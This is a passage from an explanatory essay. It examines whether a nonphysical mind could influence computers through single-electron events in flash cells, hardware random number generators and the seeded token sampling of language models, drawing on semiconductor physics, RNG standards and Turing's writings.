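where J is the current per unit of area and E is the electric field. For silicon dioxide, A is about 10⁻⁶ A/V² and B about 2.4 × 10⁸ V/cm. The exponential is the ordinary tunneling formula applied to a triangle. The triangle's thickness is its height divided by the field, so halving the field doubles the distance that the electron has to tunnel.

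At 10 MV/cm, the exponent is −24 and the current is about 0.004 A/cm², so a cell measuring 20 by 20 nanometers would receive one electron every ten microseconds. At 12 MV/cm, it would receive about seven per microsecond. At 5 MV/cm, the exponent is −48 and the current is about 10¹¹ times smaller than at 10 MV/cm, so the cell would receive one electron every 13 days. The same oxide can therefore let electrons in quickly during writing and hold them for years afterward. Miccoli's figures imply a field of only about 3 MV/cm in an idle written cell.

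Physics fixes these rates but leaves open when each electron crosses.

### Counting the electrons

Miccoli gives the example of a 60-nanometer cell. The capacitance between its control gate and floating gate is about 30 attofarads (30 × 10⁻¹⁸ farads), so each electron raises the threshold voltage by about 5.3 millivolts. One writing pulse raises it by 312 millivolts, which takes about 58 electrons (Miccoli rounds this to 50). If the electrons cross independently, the number varies from pulse to pulse by about √58 ≈ 7.6 electrons, or 13 percent.

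Smaller cells need fewer electrons for the same threshold shift. Miccoli's approximate capacitance formula gives about 8 attofarads for a 20-nanometer cell of the same height, so one electron shifts the threshold by 20 millivolts. The table shows how many electrons would separate neighboring values if the windows shared a range of 6 volts, assumed here to keep the numbers round.

| Bits per cell | Windows | Electrons per window at 8 attofarads | Electrons per window at 30 attofarads |
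|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 150 | 560 |
| 2 | 4 | 75 | 280 |
| 3 | 8 | 37 | 140 |
| 4 | 16 | 19 | 70 |

Most chips now stack their cells in vertical strings, a design called 3D NAND. Spinelli, Malavena and colleagues (2021), in *Random Telegraph Noise in 3D NAND Flash Memories*, note that these cells are larger than the last generation of flat cells and that a single electron affects them less. The right-hand column is therefore probably closer to a current chip, though manufacturers publish little about this.

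Monzio Compagnoni, Sottocornola Spinelli and colleagues measured the scatter in these counts in *First evidence for injection statistics accuracy limitations in NAND Flash*. They studied cells from 90 down to 60 nanometers and found that the scatter grew as the cells shrank. In *First Detection of Single-Electron Charging of the Floating Gate of NAND Flash*, Lacaita, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues (2015) later used simple, conventional measurements to detect single electrons arriving on the floating gate of a mainstream cell.

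The electrons are not quite independent, however. Each one that lands weakens the field in the oxide, which makes the next crossing less likely. Monzio Compagnoni, Sottocornola Spinelli and Gusmeroli (2008), in *Ultimate accuracy for the NAND Flash program algorithm*, found that the effect is negligible when few electrons cross and clear when many do. For an average of n electrons, Miccoli gives the scatter as

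σ = √((1 − f⁻ⁿ)/ln f),

where f is the factor by which each electron cuts the current. In the 60-nanometer cells f was 1.0068, a cut of about 0.7 percent per electron. The scatter for 58 electrons is then 6.9 instead of 7.6. For 600 electrons it is 12 instead of 24, and it grows hardly any further. If a mind brought a few extra electrons across early in a long pulse, fewer would tend to follow, and the cell would end up closer to its usual charge.

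### Pulse, check, repeat

The chip uses a series of short pulses to put the right charge in a cell. *Error Characterization, Mitigation, and Recovery in Flash Memory Based Solid-State Drives* (2017) describes the usual procedure, incremental step-pulse programming. After each pulse, the chip checks the cell's threshold voltage against a target and applies another pulse if the cell has not reached it. The pulse voltage goes up by a fixed step each time, and once the process settles, each pulse raises the threshold voltage by about the same amount as that step.

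If a mind prevented five electrons from crossing during one pulse, the cell might fall short of its target, in which case the chip would pulse it again.

When a cell is near its target, a single electron can have a large effect. A cell one electron short gets another pulse and some 58 more electrons, while a cell that has just reached the target gets none. The checking circuit therefore amplifies one tunneling event almost sixtyfold. But the procedure allows for this difference, and both cells normally end up inside the same window, so the chip reads the same value from each.

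Too many electrons are a bigger problem for the chip than too few, because the pulses only add charge and removing it means erasing the whole block. The four-bit cell in the right-hand column of the table is written in steps of 200 millivolts, or about 37 electrons. If the cell is just short of its target, the last pulse would have to deliver about 70 electrons to carry it into the next window. If the electrons tunnel independently, that happens about once in a million times. This is rare, but far more likely than upsetting a node through a processor's gate, for which the corresponding figure was 10⁻⁶⁶⁰⁰. A mind that put a wrong value in a flash cell this way would be causing an error that already happens occasionally by chance.

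Chipmakers can make such an overshoot rarer by using smaller steps near the target. Miccoli simulated procedures with two checks, in which the chip switches to smaller steps once a cell passes the lower check.

### What error correction does with a wrong value

Flash chips produce many wrong bits even without any mental influence. The rate before correction, called the raw bit error rate, varies with the design. A fresh chip may return one wrong bit in a million or one in ten thousand, and a worn one may return one in a thousand or more. The controller, a small processor inside the drive, corrects nearly all of these errors before the computer receives the data. The industry standard allows consumer drives no more than about one uncorrectable error per 10¹⁵ bits read, and data-center drives one per 10¹⁶.

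An example shows how the two rates can be so far apart. Suppose the controller stores each kilobyte with 560 check bits, enough for one common type of code to correct any 40 wrong bits. At a raw error rate of one in a thousand, the resulting block of about 8,750 bits contains about nine wrong bits on average. Only about three blocks in 10¹⁵ contain more than 40. Newer drives use stronger codes.

A mind would accomplish nothing by flipping one bit in such a block. Valid blocks differ in at least 81 places, so the mind would have to flip at least 41 bits, all in the right places, for the controller to decode the result as a different valid block. If it flipped 41 bits at random, the controller would almost certainly report the block as unreadable.

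The controller also makes the right cell harder to find. According to Cai and colleagues, it scrambles data before writing because some patterns of charge cause more errors than others, and in some drives it also compresses or encrypts the data. The controller moves data between blocks to spread wear, without notifying the computer. The mind would need to know where a file was at that moment and how the controller had transformed it.

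Error correction eventually fails as cells wear out. Cai and colleagues report that older one-bit cells survived about 150,000 rounds of writing and erasing, but two-bit cells of 15 to 19 nanometers survived only about 3,000. Past that point, the raw errors can exceed what the code corrects, and data is usually lost.

### Electrons that escape, and electrons that come and go

Writing and erasing wear a cell out because electrons forced through the oxide leave defects behind. An electron that would almost never tunnel through the whole oxide can tunnel to a defect and then tunnel the rest of the way. Because the chance of tunneling falls exponentially with distance, two short crossings are far more likely than one long one. Miccoli gives this leakage through defects as one reason manufacturers have not made the tunnel oxide thinner than 7 or 8 nanometers.

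Defects also trap electrons temporarily. *Resolving discrete emission events* reports that the threshold voltage of cells smaller than 30 nanometers drifted in visible steps while they stored data, as single charges moved into or out of the oxide. One such step could change the value read from a cell already at the edge of its window. The error-correcting code would then treat it like any other wrong bit.

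The largest effect of a single electron comes from random telegraph noise, in which a cell's current jumps between two levels as a defect near the channel captures and releases an electron. Spinelli and colleagues cite jumps of up to 60 percent of the current in 90-nanometer cells, and shifts in threshold voltage of up to 700 millivolts. A 700-millivolt shift is over a hundred times the shift caused by one electron on the floating gate in Miccoli's example. The current in a very small channel runs along a few narrow paths, and an electron trapped directly above one of them can shut that path off.

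In a four-bit cell with a range of 6 volts, a shift of 700 millivolts spans nearly two of the voltage windows that represent stored values. A single electron could therefore change the value that the chip reads, which makes the cell a much better amplifier than the synapse.

Jumps of that size are unusual. Across a chip, the share of cells with a jump larger than some voltage ΔV falls roughly as exp(−ΔV/λ), where λ depends on the design. If λ were 20 millivolts, about one cell in 22,000 would jump by more than 200 millivolts. In a chip with 300 billion cells, that would be about 14 million cells, so error-correcting codes have to handle them. Spinelli and colleagues conclude that most cells in 3D chips have some telegraph noise, though published comparisons differ on whether it is worse than in flat ones.

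Telegraph noise can also cause errors in the check between pulses. If a defect happens to hold an electron during the check, the cell appears to have reached its target threshold voltage, and the chip stops the pulses too early. When the electron leaves, the threshold voltage drops below the target.

It is less certain that physics leaves these jumps undetermined, as a dualist needs. Electrons can tunnel into and out of defects, but the rates also depend on temperature, which suggests that heat contributes to the jumps. Beck and Eccles faced the same difficulty at the synapse. In practice, the jumps are unpredictable enough that engineers have used them to generate random bits.

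### When a program consults flash

A flash cell can influence a program only when the program uses the data in that cell. NAND flash, the type in solid-state drives, reads and writes whole pages of 8 to 16 kilobytes, and a computer normally copies a page into its main memory before using it. NOR flash, the other main type, gives quick access to individual cells, so small devices such as appliance controllers often run programs directly from it.

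But NOR flash usually writes by hot-electron injection rather than tunneling. Miccoli explains that it speeds up electrons in the channel until some have enough energy to go over the barrier, and uses tunneling only to erase. So in the flash that programs read most directly, most of the electrons that set a cell's final value have not tunneled. Telegraph noise affects both types of flash. *Fundamental Limitations to the Width of the Programmed VT Distribution* finds that in NOR flash this noise limits the accuracy of writing more than variation in the number of electrons does.

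A language model's parameters typically sit in a file on a solid-state drive. The computer loads them into faster memory once, when the model starts, and the model then answers thousands of questions without reading the file again. A mind acting through the drive could therefore only alter the file beforehand, not choose a word in the middle of an answer, and the alteration would be the same for every question until someone replaced the file. Some devices with little memory fetch parameters from flash while answering, but each page still passes through error correction first.

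### Analog computing in flash

Some chips use flash cells to do arithmetic as well as to store numbers, and here the protections described above largely disappear. The main operation in a neural network is to multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. In an analog flash chip, the charge in a cell sets how easily it conducts, and this represents the weight. The input arrives as a voltage. The current through the cell is then the product of the two, and the currents of all the cells on a shared wire add up by themselves:

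I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ,

where G is each cell's conductance and V the voltage applied to it. A converter at the end of the wire turns the total current into a digital number. Engineers have built neural-network chips on this principle because it saves the energy of moving weights back and forth between memory and processor.

No error-correcting code checks the individual cells during this sum. An ordinary memory cell that is slightly off still falls inside its window and reads correctly, but in an analog cell any small error goes into the total. When a defect traps an electron, the weight changes for as long as the electron stays there.

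The other cells on the wire still dilute a change in any one cell. Suppose 1,000 cells contribute equally, and the converter divides their full current into 256 steps. A telegraph jump of 10 percent in one cell changes the total by 0.01 percent, or about a fortieth of a step, so it changes the converter's output about once in 40 times, by one step. The largest jumps that Spinelli and colleagues cite, at 60 percent, would change it about once in six or seven times. Networks usually tolerate a change of one step, but if two possible answers were almost tied, it could decide between them, and no later stage would have a correct value to compare it with.

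The other 999 cells are noisy as well. If each one's current varied independently by 1 percent, the total would vary by about 0.03 percent, three times the effect of the 10 percent jump. Whether that jump changed the result would then depend on the other cells' currents at that instant. A mind acting through one defect would have to take all of them into account, as it would if it relied on the butterfly effect in a brain.

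Analog flash has one advantage for matching a mind to memory cells: each cell holds the same weight for as long as the network stays on the chip, whereas the meaning of a bit in ordinary memory changes with the software. A mind joined to such a chip could, in principle, have a fixed relation to each cell, as Eccles imagined between a psychon and its dendron. The effect of the weight would still vary with the input, since strengthening a connection may favor the right answer to one question and the wrong answer to another.

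The noise in a running analog chip comes from defects and from the flow of current through the channel. Fowler–Nordheim tunneling, if the chip uses it at all, has finished its work once the weights are in place. A device in which this tunneling does the computing itself also exists. *A Fowler-Nordheim Integrator can Track the Density of Prime Numbers* (2017) describes a circuit with a floating gate that electrons continuously tunnel onto or off. As the charge drains away, the field weakens and the tunneling slows. If the voltage V follows the Fowler–Nordheim law, then dV/dt = −aV²·exp(−b/V), and the solution is

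V = b/ln(abt + c),

where a and b depend on the device, t is the time and c depends on the starting voltage. The share of whole numbers near N that are prime is about 1/ln N, so the voltage falls over time in the same way that primes thin out.

The circuit can follow this curve only because so many electrons take part that their individual timings average out. With a capacitance of 1 picofarad, for example, a one-volt change would take about 6 million electrons, and one electron would change the output by less than a millionth of a volt.

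## Where does a hardware random number generator get its randomness?

Engineers design most circuits so that the randomness of single electrons averages out. In a hardware random number generator, they instead amplify microscopic noise until it determines the value of a bit. Computers need random bits mainly for cryptographic keys, which are secure only if nobody can guess them.

A hardware random number generator gets its unpredictability from noise in a physical component called the entropy source. *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists ring oscillators, thermal noise, shot noise, jitter and metastability among the physical sources. A key is safe as long as no attacker can predict it, so the list does not separate quantum noise from classical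 noise, although a dualist has to.

### A latch balanced between 0 and 1

Intel has built a random number generator into its processors since the Ivy Bridge chips of 2012. *Analysis of Intel's Ivy Bridge Digital Random Number Generator* (Hamburg, Kocher and Marson, 2012) explains how it works. Intel paid for the review and supplied the test data, which came from pre-production chips.

The entropy source is a latch, a loop of two inverters like the one that holds a bit in static memory. A clock signal repeatedly brings the latch to a point midway between 0 and 1, where it is metastable, like a pencil standing on its tip. The loop then amplifies any small difference between its two sides until one is at 1 and the other at 0. If the sides are closely balanced, the result depends on thermal noise, the small voltage fluctuations caused by the random motion of electrons in any warm conductor. The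 latch produces about 3 billion bits a second.

One electron matters far more in the generator's latch than in a logic gate, where it takes thousands to change a bit. At room temperature, thermal noise on a 1-femtofarad node is about 2 millivolts, or the charge of about 13 electrons. In a perfectly balanced latch with that capacitance, one extra electron would raise the chance of a 1 from 50 to roughly 53 percent. Intel's capacitors may well be larger, which would weaken each electron's effect.

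No two transistors match exactly, so an unadjusted latch would nearly always settle on the same value. Intel's circuit corrects the imbalance with two capacitors. After each 1, it moves a fixed amount of charge between them, which makes a 0 more likely next time, and after each 0 it does the opposite. In the ideal case that Hamburg and colleagues modeled, each step is a tenth of the typical size of the noise. Ten 1s in a row, starting from perfect balance, would therefore cut the chance of an eleventh to about 16 percent.

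This feedback would counteract a mind that consistently favored 1s. Over a long run, the charge moved after 1s must match the charge moved after 0s, or the capacitors would keep drifting out of balance. The proportion of 1s therefore depends on the sizes of the two steps. If a mind pushed steadily toward 1, the capacitors would shift until they canceled the push, and the proportion would return to its earlier value. To have a lasting effect, the mind would have to favor a 1 at some moments and a 0 at others.

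The raw bits are biased. On the chips that Intel tested, the shares of 1s and 0s typically differed by 12 percentage points, as in a split of 44 to 56, and on the worst chip by almost 25. Unequal steps would produce such a bias. Hamburg and colleagues also tried to predict bits by tracking the charge on the capacitors. In data from a running processor, their estimates correlated with the output, as expected, but the bits remained unpredictable.

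### Oscillators, diodes and flash cells

Other generators turn noise into irregular timing. Cryptography Research's *Analysis of the Intel Random Number Generator* (1999) describes an earlier Intel design in which amplified thermal noise from a resistor varied the speed of an oscillator. That oscillator determined when the circuit read a second, much faster one. Because the readings came at irregular moments, some were 0 and others were 1.

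A ring oscillator needs only ordinary logic gates, an odd number of inverters connected in a loop. The loop has no stable state, so its voltage keeps switching between 0 and 1. Noise makes each switch slightly early or late, which engineers call jitter. Suppose the ring takes 1,000 picoseconds per cycle, with 2 picoseconds of random jitter. Early and late switches partly cancel, so the total jitter grows only with the square root of the number of cycles. It reaches 500 picoseconds, or half a cycle, after about 62,500 cycles, which take 62.5 microseconds. Reading the ring at that interval gives about 16,000 bits a second, each almost equally likely to be 0 or 1. Designers often combine many rings to produce bits faster.

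Each of those bits depends on the noise of tens of thousands of cycles, so a single electron seldom determines its value. Ordinary outside influences can also affect the rings. Researchers have synchronized them by feeding a signal into the power supply, which makes the jitter easier to predict.

An avalanche diode amplifies single electrons. A strong electric field accelerates an electron until it knocks others loose from their atoms, and these knock loose still more, producing a pulse of current. The generator takes its bits from the timing or size of the pulses. Heat, light or tunneling may free the first electron. In diodes that break down below about 5 volts, most electrons tunnel across the junction and the avalanche matters less.

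Some experimental generators use a resonant-tunneling diode, which has two thin barriers with a narrow layer between them. Electrons cross easily only if their energy matches a level that the layer allows. As the circuit raises the current, the voltage across the diode jumps, and the current at which it jumps varies from one attempt to the next. The circuit turns this variation into bits. The device depends on tunneling, but heat and the circuit's own electrical noise also affect when the voltage jumps.

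Flash memory can supply random bits without added hardware. A program partly writes a cell until its threshold voltage is close to the level at which the chip distinguishes 0 from 1. Random telegraph noise from a single trapped electron then makes repeated readings switch between the two. The program records how long each value lasts and turns the durations into bits.

### Photons in a phone

A quantum random number generator (qRNG) is designed to get its randomness from a quantum measurement. The simplest design sends single photons at a half-silvered mirror, with one detector for photons that pass through and another for those that bounce off. *Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* uses this as its example of a quantum coin. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nothing determines in advance which detector will register the photon.

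Phones use a more compact design. The Galaxy A Quantum, which Samsung began selling in South Korea in 2020, contains a chip 2.5 millimeters wide from the Swiss company ID Quantique. In the chip, a light-emitting diode shines on an image sensor like a camera's, and the number of photons each pixel detects varies randomly. If the average is 400, the count typically differs from it by about 20.

If the sensor counted photons perfectly and gave a 1 for an odd number and a 0 for an even one, one extra photon would always flip the bit. A real sensor adds thermal noise from its electronics, so the designers have to estimate how much of the variation comes from the light. Some of a "quantum" chip's raw bits may therefore come from the same kind of noise that Intel's latch uses.

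### Is thermal noise quantum?

Engineers usually treat thermal noise as classical. The standard formula for the noise in a resistor is

⟨V²⟩ = 4kTRΔf,

where ⟨V²⟩ is the average squared voltage, k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature, R the resistance and Δf the range of frequencies. Planck's constant does not appear. It matters only when the energy hf of one quantum at frequency f is comparable to the thermal energy kT. At room temperature and 3 gigahertz, hf is about a two-thousandth of kT, so quantum mechanics hardly changes the predicted amount of noise. On the classical view, the electrons' earlier motions settle which way the latch falls, and it looks random only because nobody can track them.

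Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, argue that all the probabilities people successfully use to describe the physical world have a quantum origin. They model a gas or liquid as a set of billiard balls. By the uncertainty principle, a ball cannot have both an exact position and an exact sideways motion, so its aim at the next ball is uncertain by some distance Δb. Each collision magnifies the uncertainty, which after n collisions becomes

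Δbₙ = Δb(1 + 2l/r)ⁿ,

where l is the distance between collisions and r the radius of a ball. Once Δbₙ is as large as r, it is uncertain which ball will be hit next. For real billiards this takes about eight collisions. For water molecules it takes less than one, and for air the uncertainty is many times the size of a molecule even before the first collision.

They extend the argument to a coin toss. Random molecular motion in the nerves makes the timing of a flip uncertain by about a millisecond, which they estimate is enough to change the coin's rotation by half a turn. If so, the randomness of a fair coin toss comes from quantum uncertainty in the body of the person who tosses it.

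Quantum effects should matter at least as much for electrons in silicon as they do for water, though Albrecht and Phillips do not calculate the silicon case. An electron moving at thermal speed in silicon has a wavelength of about 12 nanometers, some 50 times the distance between neighboring atoms. It has no exact path between collisions that a classical calculation could follow.

The engineers' formula can still be right, because it predicts the amount of noise, while Albrecht and Phillips ask why one fluctuation occurs and not another. Their calculations show that quantum uncertainty would be large enough to produce the randomness. This is a good case within standard quantum mechanics, but their models are simple, and Albrecht and Phillips acknowledge that the argument doesn't hold under every interpretation. The statistics of a latch's output couldn't settle whether the randomness is quantum,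 since the bits would look the same either way.

For a dualist, the dispute matters because it bears on whether the latch meets the first condition, that physics leaves the event open. If the noise is classical, a mind could change the bit only by overriding the motions that would have produced it. If Albrecht and Phillips are right, the outcomes of the latch and the ring oscillator are as open as a photon's path at a mirror. The same would be true of a vesicle that opens because of heat, so Beck and Eccles would not have needed tunneling to find an undetermined event.

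A photon counter would still be the easier site to use, because one photon changes the count by one regardless of the others, while one electron's effect on the latch depends on how all the other electrons move.

### Checking the raw bits

Before using the raw bits, the generator checks whether its entropy source has failed. The 2012 Intel design counts six short patterns in every block of 256 bits. The number of 1s, for example, has to be between 110 and 164. About 1 percent of perfectly random blocks fail these tests, so one failure is weak evidence of a fault. Intel (2025) states that the generator stops issuing numbers if the source fails during operation.

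*Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2026) compares the American and German rules for checking these generators. NIST, the American standards body, defines two continuous tests. The repetition count test detects a value repeated too many times in a row, and the adaptive proportion test detects a value that occurs too often within a block. The German rules require a test at start-up, a test for total failure and an "online" test of quality during operation. They also require a stochastic model, which is a mathematical account of how the physical noise produces random bits. Statistical tests alone can disprove a claim about entropy but cannot prove it.

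The current versions of these rules are fairly new. NIST's SP 800-90 series has three parts, and the part on building complete generators became final in September 2025. The edition on entropy sources listed by NIST (2018) is still current. The part on pseudorandom generators is in its first revision. NIST (2025) has asked for comments on a second, which was still in progress in April 2026 according to a conference notice, ICMC's *NIST Update on SP 800-90A (DRBGs)* (2026). The German rules, AIS 20/31, reached version 3.0 with *A proposal for: Functionality classes for random number generators* (2024) from BSI, the federal office for information security.

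Health tests would detect a mind that forced a long run of 1s, but not one that changed a single bit or chose among the 99 percent of possible blocks that pass.

### How conditioning scatters a bias

Conditioning turns biased or correlated raw noise into nearly uniform bits. A very simple method applies XOR to each pair of raw bits, giving 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If each raw bit is 1 with probability p, independently of the others, the result is 1 with probability 2p(1 − p). Applying XOR again to pairs of results reduces four raw bits to one.

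| Chance of a 1 in the raw bits | After XOR of two bits | After XOR of four bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.4800 | 0.4992 |
| 0.56 | 0.4928 | 0.4999 |
| 0.51 | 0.4998 | 0.49999992 |

Suppose a mind raises the chance of a 1 from 50 to 51 percent. After one XOR, the bias is 50 times smaller and reversed, so the output has very slightly more 0s than 1s.

A method devised by John von Neumann removes a steady bias completely. It takes bits in pairs, outputs 0 for 01 and 1 for 10, and discards 00 and 11. Because 01 and 10 are equally likely however large the bias is, the output has equal chances of being 0 or 1, but the method discards at least half the pairs. A mind could still push the output toward 1 by favoring 1s in the first position and 0s in the second, but it would have to know which bit of each pair came first.

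Modern generators usually condition with cryptographic functions, which spread a change in the input much more thoroughly. A standard one, SHA-256, turns any input into 256 bits. The computer codes for the letters "a" and "c" differ in one bit. The output of SHA-256 begins 11001010 10010111 for "a" and 00101110 01111101 for "c". The two outputs differ in 16 of their first 32 bits.

Intel's current generator feeds 512 raw bits through AES, a standard encryption algorithm, to produce 128 conditioned bits. It uses more bits than it produces because the raw bits are partly predictable. Hamburg and colleagues estimated that each raw bit contains at least half a bit of unpredictability. If so, 512 raw bits contain at least 256 bits of unpredictability, twice what the output can hold.

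A mind that wanted one particular conditioned bit to be 1 would need very little physical influence, because flipping any one raw bit has about an even chance of changing the conditioned bit. If the mind could foresee the results of ten possible flips and of leaving the bits alone, there would be a more than 99.9 percent chance that at least one option would work. But to foresee those results, it would have to know the other 511 raw bits and in effect carry out the AES calculation. The right flip would change from block to block, so the mind could not learn a fixed rule such as "favor 1s".

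### From the seed to the program

The conditioned bits seed a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic algorithm that stretches a short seed into a long, random-looking sequence. Intel's version keeps a secret key and a counter. It encrypts the counter with AES to produce 128 bits, advances the counter and repeats. Fresh conditioned bits regularly change both the key and the counter.

The physicist Sean Carroll suggested that someone could bet on the millionth digit of π, which looks random but is completely fixed. Albrecht and Phillips reply that the only randomness in such a bet is in the choice of digit. A pseudorandom generator works in the same way. Its seed may come from an undetermined event, but the seed then determines the output, so a mind has no further chance to influence the output until the next seed arrives.

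Intel says its generator can produce up to 511 outputs of 128 bits from one seed, so flipping one raw bit could change about half of the roughly 65,000 output bits. But in practice it reseeds much more often. Hamburg and colleagues report that the 2012 version reseeded before every output under light or moderate use.

Programs can request these bits with an instruction called RDRAND. A second instruction, RDSEED, supplies bits for seeding other generators. According to Intel, RDSEED follows a NIST design that combines fresh noise with pseudorandom bits by XOR. Fresh noise therefore affects every output, but to choose an output bit, the mind would also have to know the pseudorandom bit that the circuit was about to combine with the noise.

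Most programs get random numbers from the operating system instead of directly from the hardware. Linux, for example, keeps an entropy pool, a block of data into which it mixes bits from sources that can include the processor's generator and the timing of events such as keystrokes and network traffic. It uses the pool to seed a pseudorandom generator, typically about once a minute after start-up. ICMC's *Non-Physical Random Number Generators According to AIS 20/31* (2026) gives Linux as a leading example of a generator based on "non-physical" noise, which comes from sources other than dedicated hardware. BSI's *Overview of Linux kernels* (2025) records which Linux versions meet the German rules.

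Mixing protects the system if one source is bad. Hamburg and colleagues recommend it even though they found Intel's generator sound. Mixing also adds to what a mind would have to know to influence the output. To steer one bit in a program through the processor's latch, the mind would have to take into account the raw block, the generator's secret key and counter, the contents of the operating system's pool, and how many random bits other programs would use first.

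None of this processing corrects the original event. A random bit has no correct value, so it can't be repaired the way an error-correcting code repairs a flipped memory bit. Changing a raw bit therefore normally changes the output. This means the entropy source meets the second and third conditions better than a logic gate or a flash cell does, provided some program acts on the bits. Its weakness is the last condition, because the mind has to match the raw event to the result it wants.

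Matching would be much easier if a program read the raw bits directly and always treated a 1 the same way. A mind would then need to know only which value it wanted and when the program would read the bit. Engineers can build such a device, but on the processors Hamburg and colleagues reviewed, Intel blocks access to the raw bits except on test chips.

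## Could random bits be used to steer what a program does?

A random bit can steer a program only if the program uses it to choose between actions. People have written such programs since the earliest computers, and one of the first people to describe them also asked whether a mind could influence the result.

### Turing's random element

The mathematician Alan Turing wanted some computers to have what he called a random element. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) gives the example of an instruction to throw a die, or do something equivalent electronically, and store the result. Turing added that observers can't normally tell whether a machine has a random element, since a program that bases its choices on the digits of π behaves much the same.

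Turing thought it was probably wise to include a random element in a machine that learns. He saw learning as a search for behavior that satisfies the teacher, and a search can try options at random instead of in order. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. This example favors the orderly search, which starts at 51 and reaches the only answer, 81, on the 31st try, while random guessing takes about 150 tries on average. But he expected learning problems to have many solutions, and an orderly search can spend a long time in a stretch that contains none.

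Turing wrote that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimeter might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He considered it essential to digital machines that small differences do not grow in this way. With a random instruction, a microscopic event can have large effects in such a machine, but only at the points in the program where the programmer allows it.

The Ferranti Mark I, a commercial computer that Manchester University began using in 1951, had an instruction for generating random numbers. According to the 1952 *Programmers' Handbook*, it took twenty random binary digits from "a resistance noise generator" and put them into the accumulator, the register that held the results of calculations. The handbook suggests using the digits to simulate a man who wanders through New York and tosses a coin twice at each corner to decide which way to go. The digits were biased,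 but combining two random numbers with the machine's XOR instruction corrected this. A program could read the noise directly, so a mind would have had an easier task on this machine than on a modern Intel processor.

Turing's 1950 paper also discusses psychokinesis, the claimed power of the mind to affect objects without physical contact. He took such claims seriously and called the statistical evidence for telepathy "overwhelming", a judgment that most scientists would reject. He imagined an interrogator who tries to tell a man from a computer by asking each to name the suits of hidden playing cards. The man is telepathic and gets 130 of 400 cards right, while the computer guesses at random and gets 104. Random guessing would average about 100 and produce 130 or more only about once in 2,000 attempts.

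But Turing added that if the computer uses a random number generator to guess, the interrogator's own psychokinesis might act on the generator. The computer might then guess right often enough that the interrogator still could not identify it. To rule out telepathy, Turing proposed putting the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room".

The card game needs only a modest influence. Two fair bits can choose one of four suits. To average 130 correct guesses out of 400 instead of 100, each bit would have to be right 57 percent of the time. The interrogator knows which suit is correct, though not necessarily which bits stand for it. If the computer took its guesses from the digits of π, the interrogator would have no physical event left to influence. Psychokinesis, if it existed, could therefore reveal whether a machine had a genuine random element, which ordinary observation normally can't.

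In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a 1951 radio talk, Turing suggested that a machine would appear to have free will if its behavior depended on "a roulette wheel or a supply of radium". He added that this was not really necessary, because a machine can seem random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. Either method would do for imitating a brain, but a dualist needs something like the radium, because a deterministic machine leaves nothing open for a mind to decide. Most modern software gets its random numbers from deterministic algorithms, so the numbers only look random.

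### How a language model picks a word

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, zᵢ is its score, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is a setting called the temperature, and lower values favor the highest-scoring tokens more strongly. In sampling, the software picks the next token at random according to these probabilities.

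Turing described a small version of the same procedure. He imagined a digital computer that imitates a less exact analog machine. To give a value for π, the computer picks one of five answers at random, with the probabilities in this table.

| Answer | Probability | Random numbers that select it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.12 | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| 3.13 | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| 3.14 | 0.55 | 0.20 to 0.75 |
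| 3.15 | 0.19 | 0.75 to 0.94 |
| 3.16 | 0.06 | 0.94 to 1.00 |

The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gives the answer whose range contains it, so a draw of 0.62 gives 3.14. If these five answers were a language model's tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the probability of 3.14 to 0.82 and reduce that of 3.12 to 0.007. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before drawing. If the software discards 3.12, no draw can produce it, even if a mind has complete control of the generator.

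At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most probable token and uses no random number. The answers can still vary a little, because a server handles many requests together and the number of requests affects how the chip rounds its sums. These rounding differences occasionally decide between two nearly tied tokens, but they depend on how busy the server is, not on a random draw.

When the software does sample, it normally uses a pseudorandom generator. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, uses the Mersenne Twister algorithm with a 32-bit seed. PyTorch, a software library behind many AI systems, uses Philox on GPUs, an algorithm that scrambles the seed together with a counter. Unless the user sets a seed, both normally get a fresh one from the operating system or the processor. vLLM, a program that many companies use to serve models, had a default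 seed of 0 in its 2025 versions. When the seed is fixed in advance like this, no physical noise enters the draws. AI companies rarely publish how they seed their commercial services.

### Finding the right seed

One seed fixes every draw, so it determines the whole answer if the question and the calculations stay the same. A mind that wanted a particular answer would have to bring about a seed that leads to it.

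Even a mind that controlled the seed completely could be unable to get the answer it wanted, because there may be no seed that produces it. Suppose the answer is 20 tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.1 given the ones before it. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.1²⁰, or one in 10²⁰. A 32-bit seed has only 4.3 billion possible values, so the chance that any of them produces the answer is about one in 23 billion. A 64-bit seed has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, which raises the chance to about one in six.

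A less specific wish is much easier to satisfy. If a million different wordings would do, each as likely as the first, about one seed in 10¹⁴ works. If the mind only wants the answer to begin with "yes", and "yes" has a probability of 0.1, one seed in ten works.

Even when a suitable seed exists, the mind has to find it. It would first need to know the probabilities that the model will compute at each of the 20 steps, which takes about 4 trillion arithmetic operations for a model with 100 billion parameters. These probabilities give a target range for each draw, like the ranges in the table. The mind would then need a seed whose first 20 random numbers all fall in their target ranges. A computer that tested a trillion seeds a second would take about three years to test 10²⁰ of them. Finding a seed close to a suitable one would not help much, because neighboring seeds usually give unrelated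 series.

The mind may also have to act long before anyone asks the question. Some servers set a seed when they start and use the resulting series of random numbers for many requests. To steer one answer, the mind would have to foresee the question and how many of those numbers other users' requests would use first. A separate seed for each request avoids this problem, but conditioning may still scramble the output of the physical events that produce the seed.

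### A fresh bit for every decision

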